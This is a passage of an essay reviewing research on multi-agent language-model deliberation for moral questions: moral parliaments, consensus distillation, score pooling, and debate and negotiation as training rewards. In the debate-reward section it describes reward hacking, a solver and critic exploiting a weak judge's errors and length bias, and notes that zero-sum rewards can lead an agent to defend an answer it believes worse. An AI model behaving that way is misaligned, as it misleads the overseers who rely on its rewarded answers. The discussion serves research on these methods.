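| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single agent | 0.8663 |
| Two rounds of debate among the five agents | 0.8698 |
| One pair of claims picked at random | 0.8827 |
| Fusion, one layer | 0.9007 |
| Fusion, up to six layers | 0.9098 |

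Fusion beat debate by 0.04 on BERTScore, but a random pair of claims also beat debate, by 0.013. About a third of fusion's advantage therefore didn't depend on weighing values. The human answers were usually short, so a reply made from two claims resembles them more than a full debated answer does. When the researchers built the reply from the two best pairs instead of one, the score fell to 0.8936. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore misses much of what matters and that the work needs human evaluation. The score also measures resemblance to one person's answer, which is an odd test for a system meant to respect many values.

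The table compares the original proposal with the four systems.

| | What stands for a theory or value | Interaction | Weights | How the outcome is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newberry and Ord | Imaginary delegates | Bargaining | The decision-maker's credences | Most votes, after a supposed lottery |
| Ouwerx and colleagues | Three models per theory | Editing each other's answers | Credences | Highest weighted score |
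| Rethink Priorities | Formulas | Calculated bargains, if the user selects them | Set by the user or based on a survey | The user's chosen method |
| Chaki and colleagues | One agent with retrieved texts | Three rounds of proposals | None | Each agent submits an allocation |
| Wu and colleagues | Five fine-tuned models | None | How much the ratings differ | Top pair of claims |

### Whether an agent represents a theory at all

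A deontologist agent is usually a general-purpose model with an instruction added to its prompt. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which three students and three GPT-4o agents discuss the ethics of a new technology. In pilot sessions, instructions such as "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced vague or complicated answers. The examples in *Automated Parliaments* have a similar weakness. When asked whether to report a colleague for cheating, Claude gave the utilitarian answer that one should do so only if it improved the company's culture overall, which restates the theory and leaves the question open.

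Seo and colleagues fixed the problem by turning each outlook into a character with an age, a subject of study, a writing style and a ranked list of values. The deontologist became a philosophy student who cares about duties and principles. The researchers then checked that each agent raised three ideas listed for it in advance, and kept testing until pilot participants found the agents distinct and representative of their outlooks.

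This makes the agent a clearer speaker, which is what a classroom needs, but it is a weak test of whether the agent follows the theory. The deontologist persona also stresses "worst-case scenarios", and avoiding the worst outcome is a concern about consequences. A philosophy student might well talk that way, but a delegate who did so would concede part of the theory's position before the bargaining began.

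Theories also differ in how well they suit the role of delegate, and designers have had to settle questions that the theories leave open. Rethink Priorities warns that its format may not fit deontologists, who care more about which acts are permissible than about how much value those acts produce, and who might behave differently in a parliament. Its Kantian delegate gives no weight to animals or to pleasure and pain, and is highly averse to risk. Many Kantians would dispute at least the first of these. Szabo and colleagues gave their deontological theory scores in the thousands to represent the force of a duty.

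Holding to a theory over a whole discussion is harder still, as the consequentialist on ADEPT's ventilator panels showed when it changed its vote.

A better check would use cases where the theory gives a clear answer that differs from the model's usual one. A utilitarian delegate should accept some sacrifices that the model normally refuses, and a Kantian delegate should refuse some that the model normally accepts. Cases where both theories give the same verdict need a different test, because a delegate could reach that verdict for reasons its theory rejects. In these cases, an expert who sees only the reasons should be able to tell which theory each delegate represents.

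### Bargaining or merely converging

When a moral parliament ends in agreement, its delegates may have reached a compromise, or they may have become more alike, as agents in discussions tend to. Two tests could distinguish these outcomes.

Bargaining changes how delegates vote but not what they value. After the deal on B, theory 1's delegate should still score the options 10, 8 and 0 when a researcher asks for its scores in private. If it now gives A a 6, it has been persuaded or has conformed. Its prompt would still contain the discussion, so the researcher should compare its scores with those of a second agent that has the same theory but did not take part.

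Changing the credences gives a second test. Suppose theory 1's credence rises from 0.45 to 0.65 and theory 2's falls to 0.15. Theory 1's delegates now expect 0.65 × 10 + 0.20 × 8 = 8.1 from the lottery, slightly more than the 8 they would get from B. A delegate who is bargaining should reject B and hold out for something better, while one who is merely agreeable will probably accept it again. Experimenters could run both tests with present models at little cost, but the published results for the four systems include neither.

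Language models might make better delegates than people in some ways. A program can let the agents believe that a lottery will decide the outcome when the option with the most votes will actually win. It can also enforce promises by casting the agreed votes itself, which removes the prisoner's dilemma. But an agent built on a model trained on Bostrom's summary may well recognise that the lottery is a pretence. Agents also need to calculate what a deal is worth to them, and these studies don't show that they do.

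### Who sets the credences

In the original proposal, the credences belong to the person making the decision, but a hospital or an AI company has no single mind whose credences it could use. Szabo and colleagues define a theory's credence as how far a society supports it, so credence measures a theory's popularity instead of how likely it is to be true. A popular theory could be badly argued, and a society that assigned credences this way could not conclude that most of its members were wrong.

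Surveys are also hard to convert into credences. Rethink Priorities used a survey that asked people which moral view they identified with most, and about 67 per cent chose utilitarianism and 3.5 per cent deontology. Someone who is 55 per cent sure of utilitarianism and someone who is certain of it would give the same answer, so the survey may exaggerate how confident the group is. It also covered only one unusual movement, and a survey of hospital patients would probably give very different results.

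Giving each theory one vote assigns them all equal credence, so it is not a neutral choice. A panel with one deontologist, one virtue ethicist and one utilitarian gives utilitarianism a third of the votes. Adding a delegate for a second version of utilitarianism raises its share to half without any new argument for it. Newberry and Ord raised this problem of counting theories as an objection to following your favourite theory. Their parliament avoids it only because someone has already fixed the credence that the delegates share out.

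Designers who cannot justify exact credences can at least report how much the verdict depends on them. In the worked example, B has the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever theory 1 has less than 77 per cent credence and theory 2 less than 62 per cent, so people who disagree widely about the theories could still accept the same verdict. The verdict is more vulnerable to changes in the scores. Multiplying theory 2's scores by about 4.4 makes C win, and people debating only the credences would not discover this.

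## Training on agreement: turning a group's consensus into data for one model

A group of agents costs several times as much to run as one agent, and its answer comes with pages of discussion. Developers can avoid that cost by having a group answer many practice questions once, then training a single model to give the answers the group reached. This method, consensus distillation, has four steps:

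1. Collect many questions. Nobody needs to know the answers.
2. Have a group of agents discuss each question and answer it.
3. Treat the most common final answer as correct, and sort the agents' written responses into those that reach it and those that don't.
4. Fine-tune one model, so that it writes more responses like those of the majority.

Researchers train a model on a group's consensus in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the majority's responses. In preference training, it learns to make those responses more likely relative to the minority's. In reinforcement learning, it writes new answers and receives a reward for each one that matches the group's. This reward depends only on the final answer, unlike in systems that score the discussion itself.

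### Two systems for reasoning problems

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 500 practice problems to three copies of a model. Each copy answered, read a summary of the others' responses and answered again. The majority vote on the last answers was treated as correct. The researchers then trained a generator and a critic for each copy. The generator, which writes first answers, trained on that copy's first responses that matched the vote. The critic, which revises answers, trained on the copy's full sequences of responses that ended on the voted answer. Some of these sequences started with a wrong answer and others with a right one, so the critic could learn both to correct mistakes and to keep good answers.

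This produces six models. Subramaniam and colleagues also trained just one model on the responses that matched the vote. The table shows the percentage of 500 competition mathematics problems that each arrangement got right.

| Model | One untrained agent | Untrained agents in debate | One trained model, alone | Trained generators and critics in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 48.9 | 60.6 |
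| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 | 46.8 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| Mistral | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 22.5 |

Each trained model, on its own, kept between a quarter and three fifths of the gain from debate. Each figure has a standard error of one to two points, so even Phi-3's 4.6-point gain could be partly chance, though all four models improved.

Repeating the process helped only when there were several models. The accuracy of the generators and critics built on Phi-3 rose from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent over five iterations. When the researchers repeatedly trained one model on its own group's answers, its accuracy levelled off after the first iteration and then fell, and its responses became much more alike.

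Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, compared ways of training on the same kind of data. Three copies of a small model answered a problem, read one another's answers and answered again. The program took the most common second answer as the consensus and marked each second response as for or against it. Each training prompt also included the messages that the agent had read, so the model practised using other agents' reasoning. The researchers tried four training methods:

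- Supervised fine-tuning used only the majority's responses.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write eight new answers to a problem. A matching answer earned 1 and any other earned 0, and training favoured answers that scored above the average. If six of the eight matched, the average was 0.75, so the six scored +0.25 and the other two −0.75. If all eight matched, every score was zero and the model learned nothing from the reward.
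- DPO, a form of preference training, paired a majority response with a minority response to the same problem.
- KTO, another form of preference training, used the same two sets of responses without pairing them.

For each pair, DPO tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log r₊ − log r₋]),

where r₊ is how many times likelier the model has become to write the majority response, r₋ is the same for the minority response, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If each of the 200 tokens in a majority response becomes 5 per cent likelier, log r₊ is about 9.8 and the loss falls to 0.32. Making the minority response less likely reduces the loss just as well, and this is mostly what happened. The training records led Samanta and colleagues to conclude that their methods mainly discouraged minority responses.

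The next table shows each model's accuracy on competition mathematics when it answered alone, in per cent.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 7.7 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3B | 27.9 | 25.9 | 35.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Phi 4B | 34.6 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Llama 8B | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 46.0 |

Imitation training hardly helped, probably because the model could already write responses like the ones it was imitating and had no examples of what to avoid. Preference training helped most, except with Phi, which improved only under GRPO.

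Part of the improvement came from learning to write shorter answers. The models were limited to 256 tokens per answer, about 190 words, and often ran out before finishing. Under this limit, a version of Llama 3B trained on three sets of mathematics problems gained 21.2 points on competition mathematics and 10.8 on school mathematics. When the researchers doubled the limit in testing, the gain shrank to 6.4 points on competition mathematics and disappeared on school mathematics. Qwen 2B kept most or all of its gains, so its training did more than shorten its answers.

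### Why agreement can stand in for correctness

On mathematics problems, agreement is a good indicator of the right answer. Samanta and colleagues checked 742 problems and found that 68.0 per cent of majority responses were right, compared with 28.1 per cent of minority responses. Training on the consensus also worked about as well as training on the true answers. Answering alone, Llama 8B scored 46.4 per cent after DPO training on the consensus and 45.1 per cent after DPO training on the true answers.

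The main reason is that a mathematics problem has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose three agents work independently, and each is right 40 per cent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over 20 wrong answers. At least two of them give the right answer on 35.2 per cent of problems, and at least two give the same wrong answer on about 5 per cent. So when a majority exists, it is right about 87 per cent of the time, although each agent is usually wrong.

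With two options, all the mistakes fall on the same wrong answer, so a majority of these agents does worse than one agent alone, as the jury theorem predicts. Moral dilemmas usually have between two and five options, so even if a dilemma has a right answer, agreement is much weaker evidence that the agents have found it than agreement on a numerical answer would be.

Majority voting can mislabel answers in mathematics too. In one published debate, the agents had to work out how far a car could go on a 12-gallon tank if it had used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. One agent correctly answered 300 miles, but the other two answered 48, so preference training would count 48 as the better answer. Sometimes there was no majority. When three untrained copies of Qwen 2B debated school mathematics problems, their final answers all differed 45.6 per cent of the time, and the program picked one at random.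 The method can still work despite such errors as long as good labels outnumber bad ones.

Discussion made the agents' votes more useful for training. In a separate test, Llama 8B scored 36.0 per cent on competition mathematics before DPO, 39.7 per cent after DPO on the agents' opening votes, and 53.1 per cent after DPO on their votes following discussion. The training prompts for the last version also included the other agents' messages. But in another comparison, leaving those messages out made little difference to how models answered alone, so the post-discussion votes and responses probably account for most of the gain.

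### Pooling moral scores without a discussion

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to moral judgments in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. Each model scores a case without communicating with the others, and a formula combines the scores. The study therefore shows the effect of pooling opinions, which is only part of what a deliberating group does.

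The researchers used 42,501 posts from "Am I the Asshole", which GPT-4o mini had shortened to at most 150 tokens each. Four models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2) scored from 0 to 1 how acceptable the writer's behaviour was. They gave separate scores for five outlooks: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. A continuous score can show a model's uncertainty, which a plain "moral" or "immoral" label does not.

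The formula assumes that each case has a hidden yes-or-no label under each outlook. A model's scores vary around one average when the label is "acceptable" and around a lower average when it is "unacceptable", following a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. Nobody knows the labels, so the program starts with a guess at each model's averages and spreads, estimates how probable each label is, and uses those probabilities to improve the guess. It repeats this until the numbers stop changing. The collective probability that an act is acceptable is

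γ = A / (A + B),

where A is the probability of seeing all the models' scores if the label is "acceptable" and B is the probability of seeing them if it is "unacceptable".

A model has more influence if its scores clearly separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.66 for acceptable acts and 0.42 for unacceptable ones. Llama 2 averaged 0.53 and 0.40, and its scores for acceptable acts were at least as spread out. With the fitted values, a score of 0.3 from GPT-4o mini divides the odds that an act is acceptable by about 30, compared with about 2.5 for the same score from Llama 2.

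This weighting protects the result from a useless judge. Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that gave 0 or 1 at random. When they took an unweighted average of the scores, the fake model agreed with the group's opinion more closely than any real model did. When they used their formula, the fake model had almost no effect.

The formula can also turn mild opinions into near certainty. If all four models score an act at 0.6, the fitted values give a collective probability of about 99 per cent. A score of 0.6 is high for most of these models, so it is stronger evidence than it looks. But the formula multiplies the four scores as if they were independent, which they are not, because the models learned from similar text. A collective probability of 99 per cent therefore does not mean that 99 per cent of judges would approve.

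### Changing what "deontology" means to a model

Llama 2 agreed least with the group, especially on deontology and utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues changed only its representation of the names of these two theories, rather than retraining the whole model.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Llama 2 splits "deontology" into three tokens and "utilitarianism" into four. The researchers copied these tokens and adjusted the copies' embeddings, along with a small added output layer, to bring the model's predicted probabilities closer to the collective ones. A penalty kept the new embeddings close to the originals. They then put the new tokens into the model and had it score the cases again.

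The table shows the F1 score, which measures how closely the cases Llama 2 called acceptable match those the group called acceptable. A perfect match scores 100. The F1 score depends on how one counts cases rated exactly 0.5.

| Outlook | How a score of 0.5 counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Unacceptable | 37.7 | 59.0 |
| Deontology | Acceptable | 56.6 | 68.1 |
| Utilitarianism | Unacceptable | 41.6 | 49.8 |
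| Utilitarianism | Acceptable | 65.6 | 68.5 |

Yuan and colleagues' main results count a neutral score of 0.5 as unacceptable. Counting it as acceptable instead nearly halves the gain on deontology and cuts the gain on utilitarianism by almost two thirds. Much of Llama 2's apparent disagreement was therefore neutrality, and part of the improvement may come from the model learning to give fewer neutral answers. Its average score also rose by about 0.02 for both acceptable and unacceptable acts, as one would expect if it had simply become more lenient.

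The gains on the main measure were smaller when the researchers added a fifth model, Moonshot, to the group. Llama 2 rose only from 38.8 to 44.9 on deontology and from 40.8 to 46.7 on utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to Moonshot, which agreed poorly with the group on deontology.

The adjustment failed when the group consisted of four Llama models. After the smallest Llama 2 model was adjusted, its agreement with the group fell from 39.8 to 37.9 on deontology and from 43.1 to 39.1 on utilitarianism. The researchers explain that the four models agreed too little to give a useful target, and present the failure as evidence that the method does not invent a consensus where none exists. But the formula still produced a probability for every case, and training pushed the model toward those probabilities. The researchers discovered the problem only when they measured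 the model again.

It is also unclear whether the collective opinion is a good target. The researchers asked people to judge 400 of the cases under the two theories. When people's verdicts were emphatic ("totally moral" or "totally immoral"), the models' collective verdict matched them in 68 per cent of cases for deontology and 78 per cent for utilitarianism. Over all 400 cases, it matched in 56 and 61 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The models' consensus is therefore least informative about human opinion on contested cases, where a moral adviser would be most useful.

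A single consensus can also hide disagreement between groups of people. In one case, a man does not want to keep his former fiancée's cat while she stays abroad for another eight months. Ten annotators from Asia judged him to be in the wrong, while ten from Europe found his behaviour acceptable. The models' consensus sided with the Asian group. Ten people per region are too few to tell us much about Asia or Europe, but a model trained on that verdict would get no information about the disagreement.

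### A 3–2 split

Suppose five agents consider who should get the last ventilator. Three choose the nurse and two choose a lottery. A trainer could record only the majority's choice, "nurse", or the full distribution, 60 per cent nurse and 40 per cent lottery. The standard training loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to the recorded answer. If p is the probability the model gives to the nurse, the loss is −log p for the majority label and −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p) for the distribution.

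| Probability the model gives to the nurse | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty, just as it would if all five agents had chosen the nurse. The loss on the distribution is lowest when the model gives the nurse a probability of 0.60, and it rises steeply as the model becomes more certain than the group was.

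Preference training is harsher on the minority answer. DPO needs a rejected response to pair with each preferred one, so unlike KTO, it can't use a unanimous case. Three responses for the nurse and two for the lottery can make six pairs, while a 4–1 split can make only four. A trainer who used every possible pair would therefore train the model most on the dilemmas that divided the group most evenly, and the lottery would be the rejected response in all six of its pairs.

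A model trained on a distribution of answers, such as a 60–40 split, may recommend the nurse to one doctor and the lottery to another who asks about the same case, and a hospital could reasonably object to that. It would be better to train the model to explain that the case is contested and give the best argument on each side, but then the training data must include the losing arguments, which the recipe normally discards or marks as bad.

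When the trainer records the split also matters. In Batra and colleagues' long debates, nearly all the groups that began in disagreement ended unanimous, so a split recorded at the end would usually be 100 to 0. The opening verdicts preserve more of the disagreement. But if the five agents are copies of one model, even the opening verdicts measure how much that model's answers vary rather than how much thoughtful people disagree.

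### What the recipe would carry over to moral questions

The two reasoning systems learn from discussions about problems with known answers, while Yuan and colleagues use moral cases but no discussion. So none of the three shows what would happen if a developer trained a model on the agreements that agents reach about moral dilemmas. The way such training works suggests three risks.

The trained model would inherit any change that discussion makes to a group's verdicts, including the utilitarian boost. By Keshmirian and colleagues' estimate for personal dilemmas, a 25 per cent chance of rating an act neutral or better would rise to about 38 per cent in a group. If a developer trained a model to match the group's ratings, and copies of that model then discussed more dilemmas and shifted by the same amount, a second round of training would raise the chance to 52 per cent, and a third to 66.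 These figures only illustrate the effect, since the shift might shrink as ratings rise and training rarely copies a group perfectly. But each round would start where the last one ended, and nothing in the process would push the ratings back down.

In a group of different models, the one that yields least to the others would have the most influence on the training data. When Claude and GPT-4.1 answered simultaneously, they mostly settled on GPT-4.1's opening verdict, so a model trained on their agreements would mainly learn GPT-4.1's leniency toward the person telling the story.

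Training would also suppress dissent along with error. In mathematics, a response that disagrees with the majority is usually wrong, so discouraging it does more good than harm. In the hospital committee, the dissenter may be the only member who knows that the nurse has resigned. If the others outvote that member, preference training treats the response that mentions the resignation as the one to avoid. Subramaniam and colleagues preserve some variety by training several models on separate data, but each model still learns only from responses that reached the majority's answer. Their method is therefore better at preserving different lines of reasoning for the same verdict than at preserving a minority verdict.

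Finally, repeated training could make a model very sure of something it had only slightly preferred. Suppose that, in dilemmas like the ventilator case, a model has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the option that helps more people. If five copies vote independently, that option wins a majority in 68 per cent of the dilemmas. If the model is then trained to choose it 68 per cent of the time, the next round produces majorities for it in 81 per cent, and after another round of training, in 95 per cent. This happens without any agent offering a new argument. The calculation also leaves out conformity, which would speed the process up.

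Samanta and colleagues measured this kind of concentration in mathematics. After one round of training, the share of school problems on which three copies of Qwen 2B all reached the same answer rose from 13.4 to 43.4 per cent, and the model's accuracy also rose. They list possible amplification of existing biases as one of the method's limitations. Subramaniam and colleagues could see that repeated training was harming their single model because they had the answers to the test problems. A developer working with moral dilemmas would have no such answers, and growing agreement alone would not show whether the model's judgment was getting better or worse.

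## Cooperative deliberation and adversarial debate as sources of reward

Fine-tuning on a group's agreed answers uses the discussion only to produce labels. Developers can also reward the discussion itself, which makes the messages agents write in successful discussions more likely. Success can mean that one agent wins and the other loses, as in adversarial debate, or that the agents find a shared answer and both earn the reward, as in cooperative deliberation. Sachdeva and van Nuenen pushed agents toward one style or the other by rewording the prompt, which left the models unchanged. Training on a reward, by contrast, also changes how a model behaves in later conversations.

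### Rewarding the winner

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, with rewards of, for example, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. After training, the model can answer without a debate, and it should have learned to give answers that withstand an opponent's objections.

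The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Nobody could list every consideration for every destination, but the person can check how long an expedited passport takes.

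Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image, and it named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if the liar could change its answer during the game.

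The liar could not fake a pixel, and real debates also need evidence that can expose a lie. The opponent must know a fact that exposes it, and the judge must be able to check that fact and be willing to change their mind. The debaters must also play nearly perfectly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment with human debaters, dropped the rule that a judge must vote against anyone caught in a lie, because even strong debaters make honest mistakes, such as misreading the text.

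*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested debate as a source of reward on mathematics problems. One copy of a model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged the solution eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A solver trained without a critic learned to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking), so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic and 74.7 per cent with one, against 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy also held up much better with a critic as training continued.

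The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left less room for nuance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved the judging of code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper warns that this is not evidence that the method works in domains where answers are harder to check.

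### When the dispute is over values

Debate can still help with a moral question. If one agent argues for giving the ventilator to the nurse, its opponent can reveal that she has resigned. It can also show that the judge's reason for choosing her would put a surgeon ahead of a cleaner in every future case, which the judge may be unwilling to accept. But if both agents agree on the facts and the implications and still disagree about whether usefulness is a fair ground for priority, neither is lying, so there is nothing to refute and the judge's own values decide who wins.

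This problem is hard to see in the holiday example because the judge is choosing their own holiday, so a taste for warm weather is a good reason. A judge who decides about ventilators is choosing for other people. Training on the judge's decisions would teach the model what that judge favours after hearing strong arguments on both sides. That view is probably better than the judge's first reaction, but another judge might favour the opposite.

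Irving and colleagues were unsure whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. They also noted that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion.

The rules suit moral questions badly in two other ways. First, a debate follows a single line of argument and can be won by pointing out one flaw, whereas a moral verdict may rest on several considerations that are weak separately but strong together. Second, an agent that switches to a different answer loses. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn from each other.

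A zero-sum reward can also encourage an agent to defend the worse answer. Suppose two agents both consider the lottery fairer. The rules let them give the same answer, in which case each wins about half the time. If one of them defends the nurse instead and persuades the judge in 60 per cent of debates, it gets more reward by arguing for the answer it thinks is worse. In mathematics, a good opponent should be able to lower that win rate by finding the error, but in ethics there may be no error to find.

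The judge can reward an agent for showing that a question has no clear answer. Alice could argue, for example, that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. A debater in the ventilator case could likewise win by showing that both choices are defensible. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if agents can win every time by pleading ignorance. They also admit that it would be hard to tell when an agent should have pleaded ignorance and did not.

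Models' existing opinions may also affect who wins a debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) ran debates on 300 subjective questions, most of them moral scenarios, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Rewarding the winners would then probably strengthen the model's starting views, whether or not those views were right.

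### Paying for the better moral argument

The closest experiment to rewarding victory in a moral debate is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026). The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each could not both be met. A small Google model, the version of Gemma 4 with about 4 billion effective parameters, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical outlook, such as Kantian or utilitarian. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and arguments that won more often earned more reward.

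Training made the model's answers more decisive and more consistent. The trained model used words like "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less often. On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options reversed its verdict 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3 per cent before training.

Its judgment did not improve in the same way. On everyday advice posts, including conflicts told from each side in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0 per cent, down from 45.3) and accepted the assumptions built into a post slightly more often (7.5 per cent, up from 5.2). Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

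These arguments competed without responding to each other, so no opponent pointed out weak premises, as one might in a debate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rewarding persuasive writing than about debate. It also used one small model and trained each version only once. The judge seemed reasonable before training, agreeing with human raters 78.5 per cent of the time when it clearly preferred one of two human-written arguments. Training with a reward based on this judge still made the model more confident but no better at moral judgment.

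### Rewarding agreement

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reach agreements instead. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,100 dilemmas, of which about 30 per cent concern high-stakes professional decisions, 40 per cent personal relationships and 30 per cent everyday etiquette. One is whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to a young parent or to an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands of people. They also generated 25 pairs of opposed personas. For example, one agent might have to spend as little as possible while the other buys the best of everything.

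Training then repeated these steps:

1. The program picks a dilemma and a pair of personas. One agent is the model in training, Qwen3-14B, and the other is a frozen copy of its current version.
2. The agents take turns proposing solutions that serve their own persona, take account of the other's, and advance the researchers' general objective. To save memory, each sees only the two most recent turns.
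3. After each turn, GPT-4o mini decides whether they have agreed on a specific plan. The negotiation fails if they have not done so within seven turns.
4. If they agree, the agent in training writes up the solution, and GPT-4o mini scores it from 0 to 5. A failed negotiation scores 0.

The program runs eight negotiations on each dilemma and compares their scores by GRPO, the method that Samanta and colleagues tried on mathematics problems. For negotiation i, the reward r and the advantage A, which determines how training changes the model, are

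r_i = the judge's score if the agents agreed, and 0 if they did not,

A_i = (r_i − the average of the eight rewards) / their standard deviation.

Suppose the eight rewards are 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 0. Their average is 3.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so a negotiation that scored 5 has an advantage of +1, one that scored 4 has +0.33, one that scored 3 has −0.33, and the failed one, which scored 0, has −2.33. The failure therefore counts seven times as heavily against its dialogue as an agreement that scored 3. In about a quarter of the training examples, all eight scores were equal, so the model learned nothing from them.

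The updates apply to the dialogue but not the final write-up, because the researchers wanted to improve how the model negotiates. Every message in a dialogue gets the same advantage, so a careful objection in the first turn gets no more credit than a polite remark in the last.

Most of the personas are not moral positions. One pair contrasts a formal business memo with a casual conversation, and another contrasts a perfectly orderly plan with one that has an element of chaos. Since the program draws the personas and the dilemma separately, two agents could discuss the ventilator while disagreeing mainly about the style of the answer.

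### What the judge was scoring

The score measures "Collective Agency", an objective the researchers proposed in earlier work. They define it as "the infinite expansion of agency across spacetime" and divide it into knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. An answer scores 5 if it advances all four without weakening any, and 3 if it relies on hidden trade-offs. Faults that earn a 1 include a "zero-sum framing". The judge's instructions describe the goal as a solution in which everyone gains more, rather than a compromise in which everyone loses a little.

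Many conflicts have such solutions, but only one patient can have the last ventilator. An agent that says plainly that the other patient will die risks a low score, while one that promises to honour both patients' dignity through a transparent process may score well without saying who gets the ventilator. The researchers also chose this objective, so a high score shows only that an answer fits their idea of a good outcome.

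In the published sample dialogue, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent must protect confidentiality and the other must seek justice. They agree almost at once that the therapist should encourage the client to confess voluntarily. Neither addresses the hard part of the dilemma, which is what the therapist should do if the client refuses. The trained model's final answer still claims that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". The evaluating model preferred this answer to the untrained model's, which it criticised for overpromising exoneration.

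Different judges also gave quite different scores. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 negotiations with the same instructions, it gave the same score as GPT-4o mini on 28, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.24. GPT-5.2 gave an average of 3.42 to negotiations that GPT-4o mini had scored 4, and 3.58 to those scored 5. The researchers point out that the order was the same, which matters most when training compares negotiations with one another. But with a gap that small, many comparisons within a group of eight would come out differently under the other judge.

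### Results of the negotiation training

During training, the share of test negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The worst scores in each group rose from about 1.6 to 3.9 while the best hardly changed, so the model mainly learned to avoid bad negotiations.

The researchers compared the trained model with the original Qwen3-14B and with a model trained on the same objective without negotiation. GPT-5.2 read each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted only consistent preferences. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-5.2 preferred the first model's answer, so 50 means no difference. "Alignment" means fit with Collective Agency.

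| Comparison | Alignment, conflict questions | Alignment, open-ended questions | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone against original | 58.0 | 68.7 | 41.8 |
| Trained to negotiate against original | 62.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Trained to negotiate against trained alone | 51.4 | 40.4 | 72.8 |

These figures come from the usual setting, in which the model picks its words partly at random. When it always picked the most likely word, the negotiating model's advantage over the original fell to 57.1 per cent on conflict resolution and 51.8 per cent on alignment in open-ended questions.

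Anantaprayoon and colleagues describe the negotiating model's alignment as comparable to that of the model trained alone. This is true for conflict questions, but the negotiating model lost about 60 per cent of the comparisons on open-ended ones. Its accuracy on tests of instruction following, science and mathematics changed by about two points or less.

The conflict-resolution gains are the most interesting result, but it is unclear what caused them. The model trained alone practised on ordinary planning questions and scored its own answers, so it differed from the negotiating model in its training questions, its judge and the absence of negotiation. The researchers say they did not test which part of the method mattered.

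In their data, quick agreement is also a poor sign of a good solution. The model trained alone needed 1.67 rounds to agree and the original needed 2.07, yet the original won most of the comparisons between them on conflict resolution. The researchers warn that faster agreement may reflect "premature compromise".

### Why conceding early can pay

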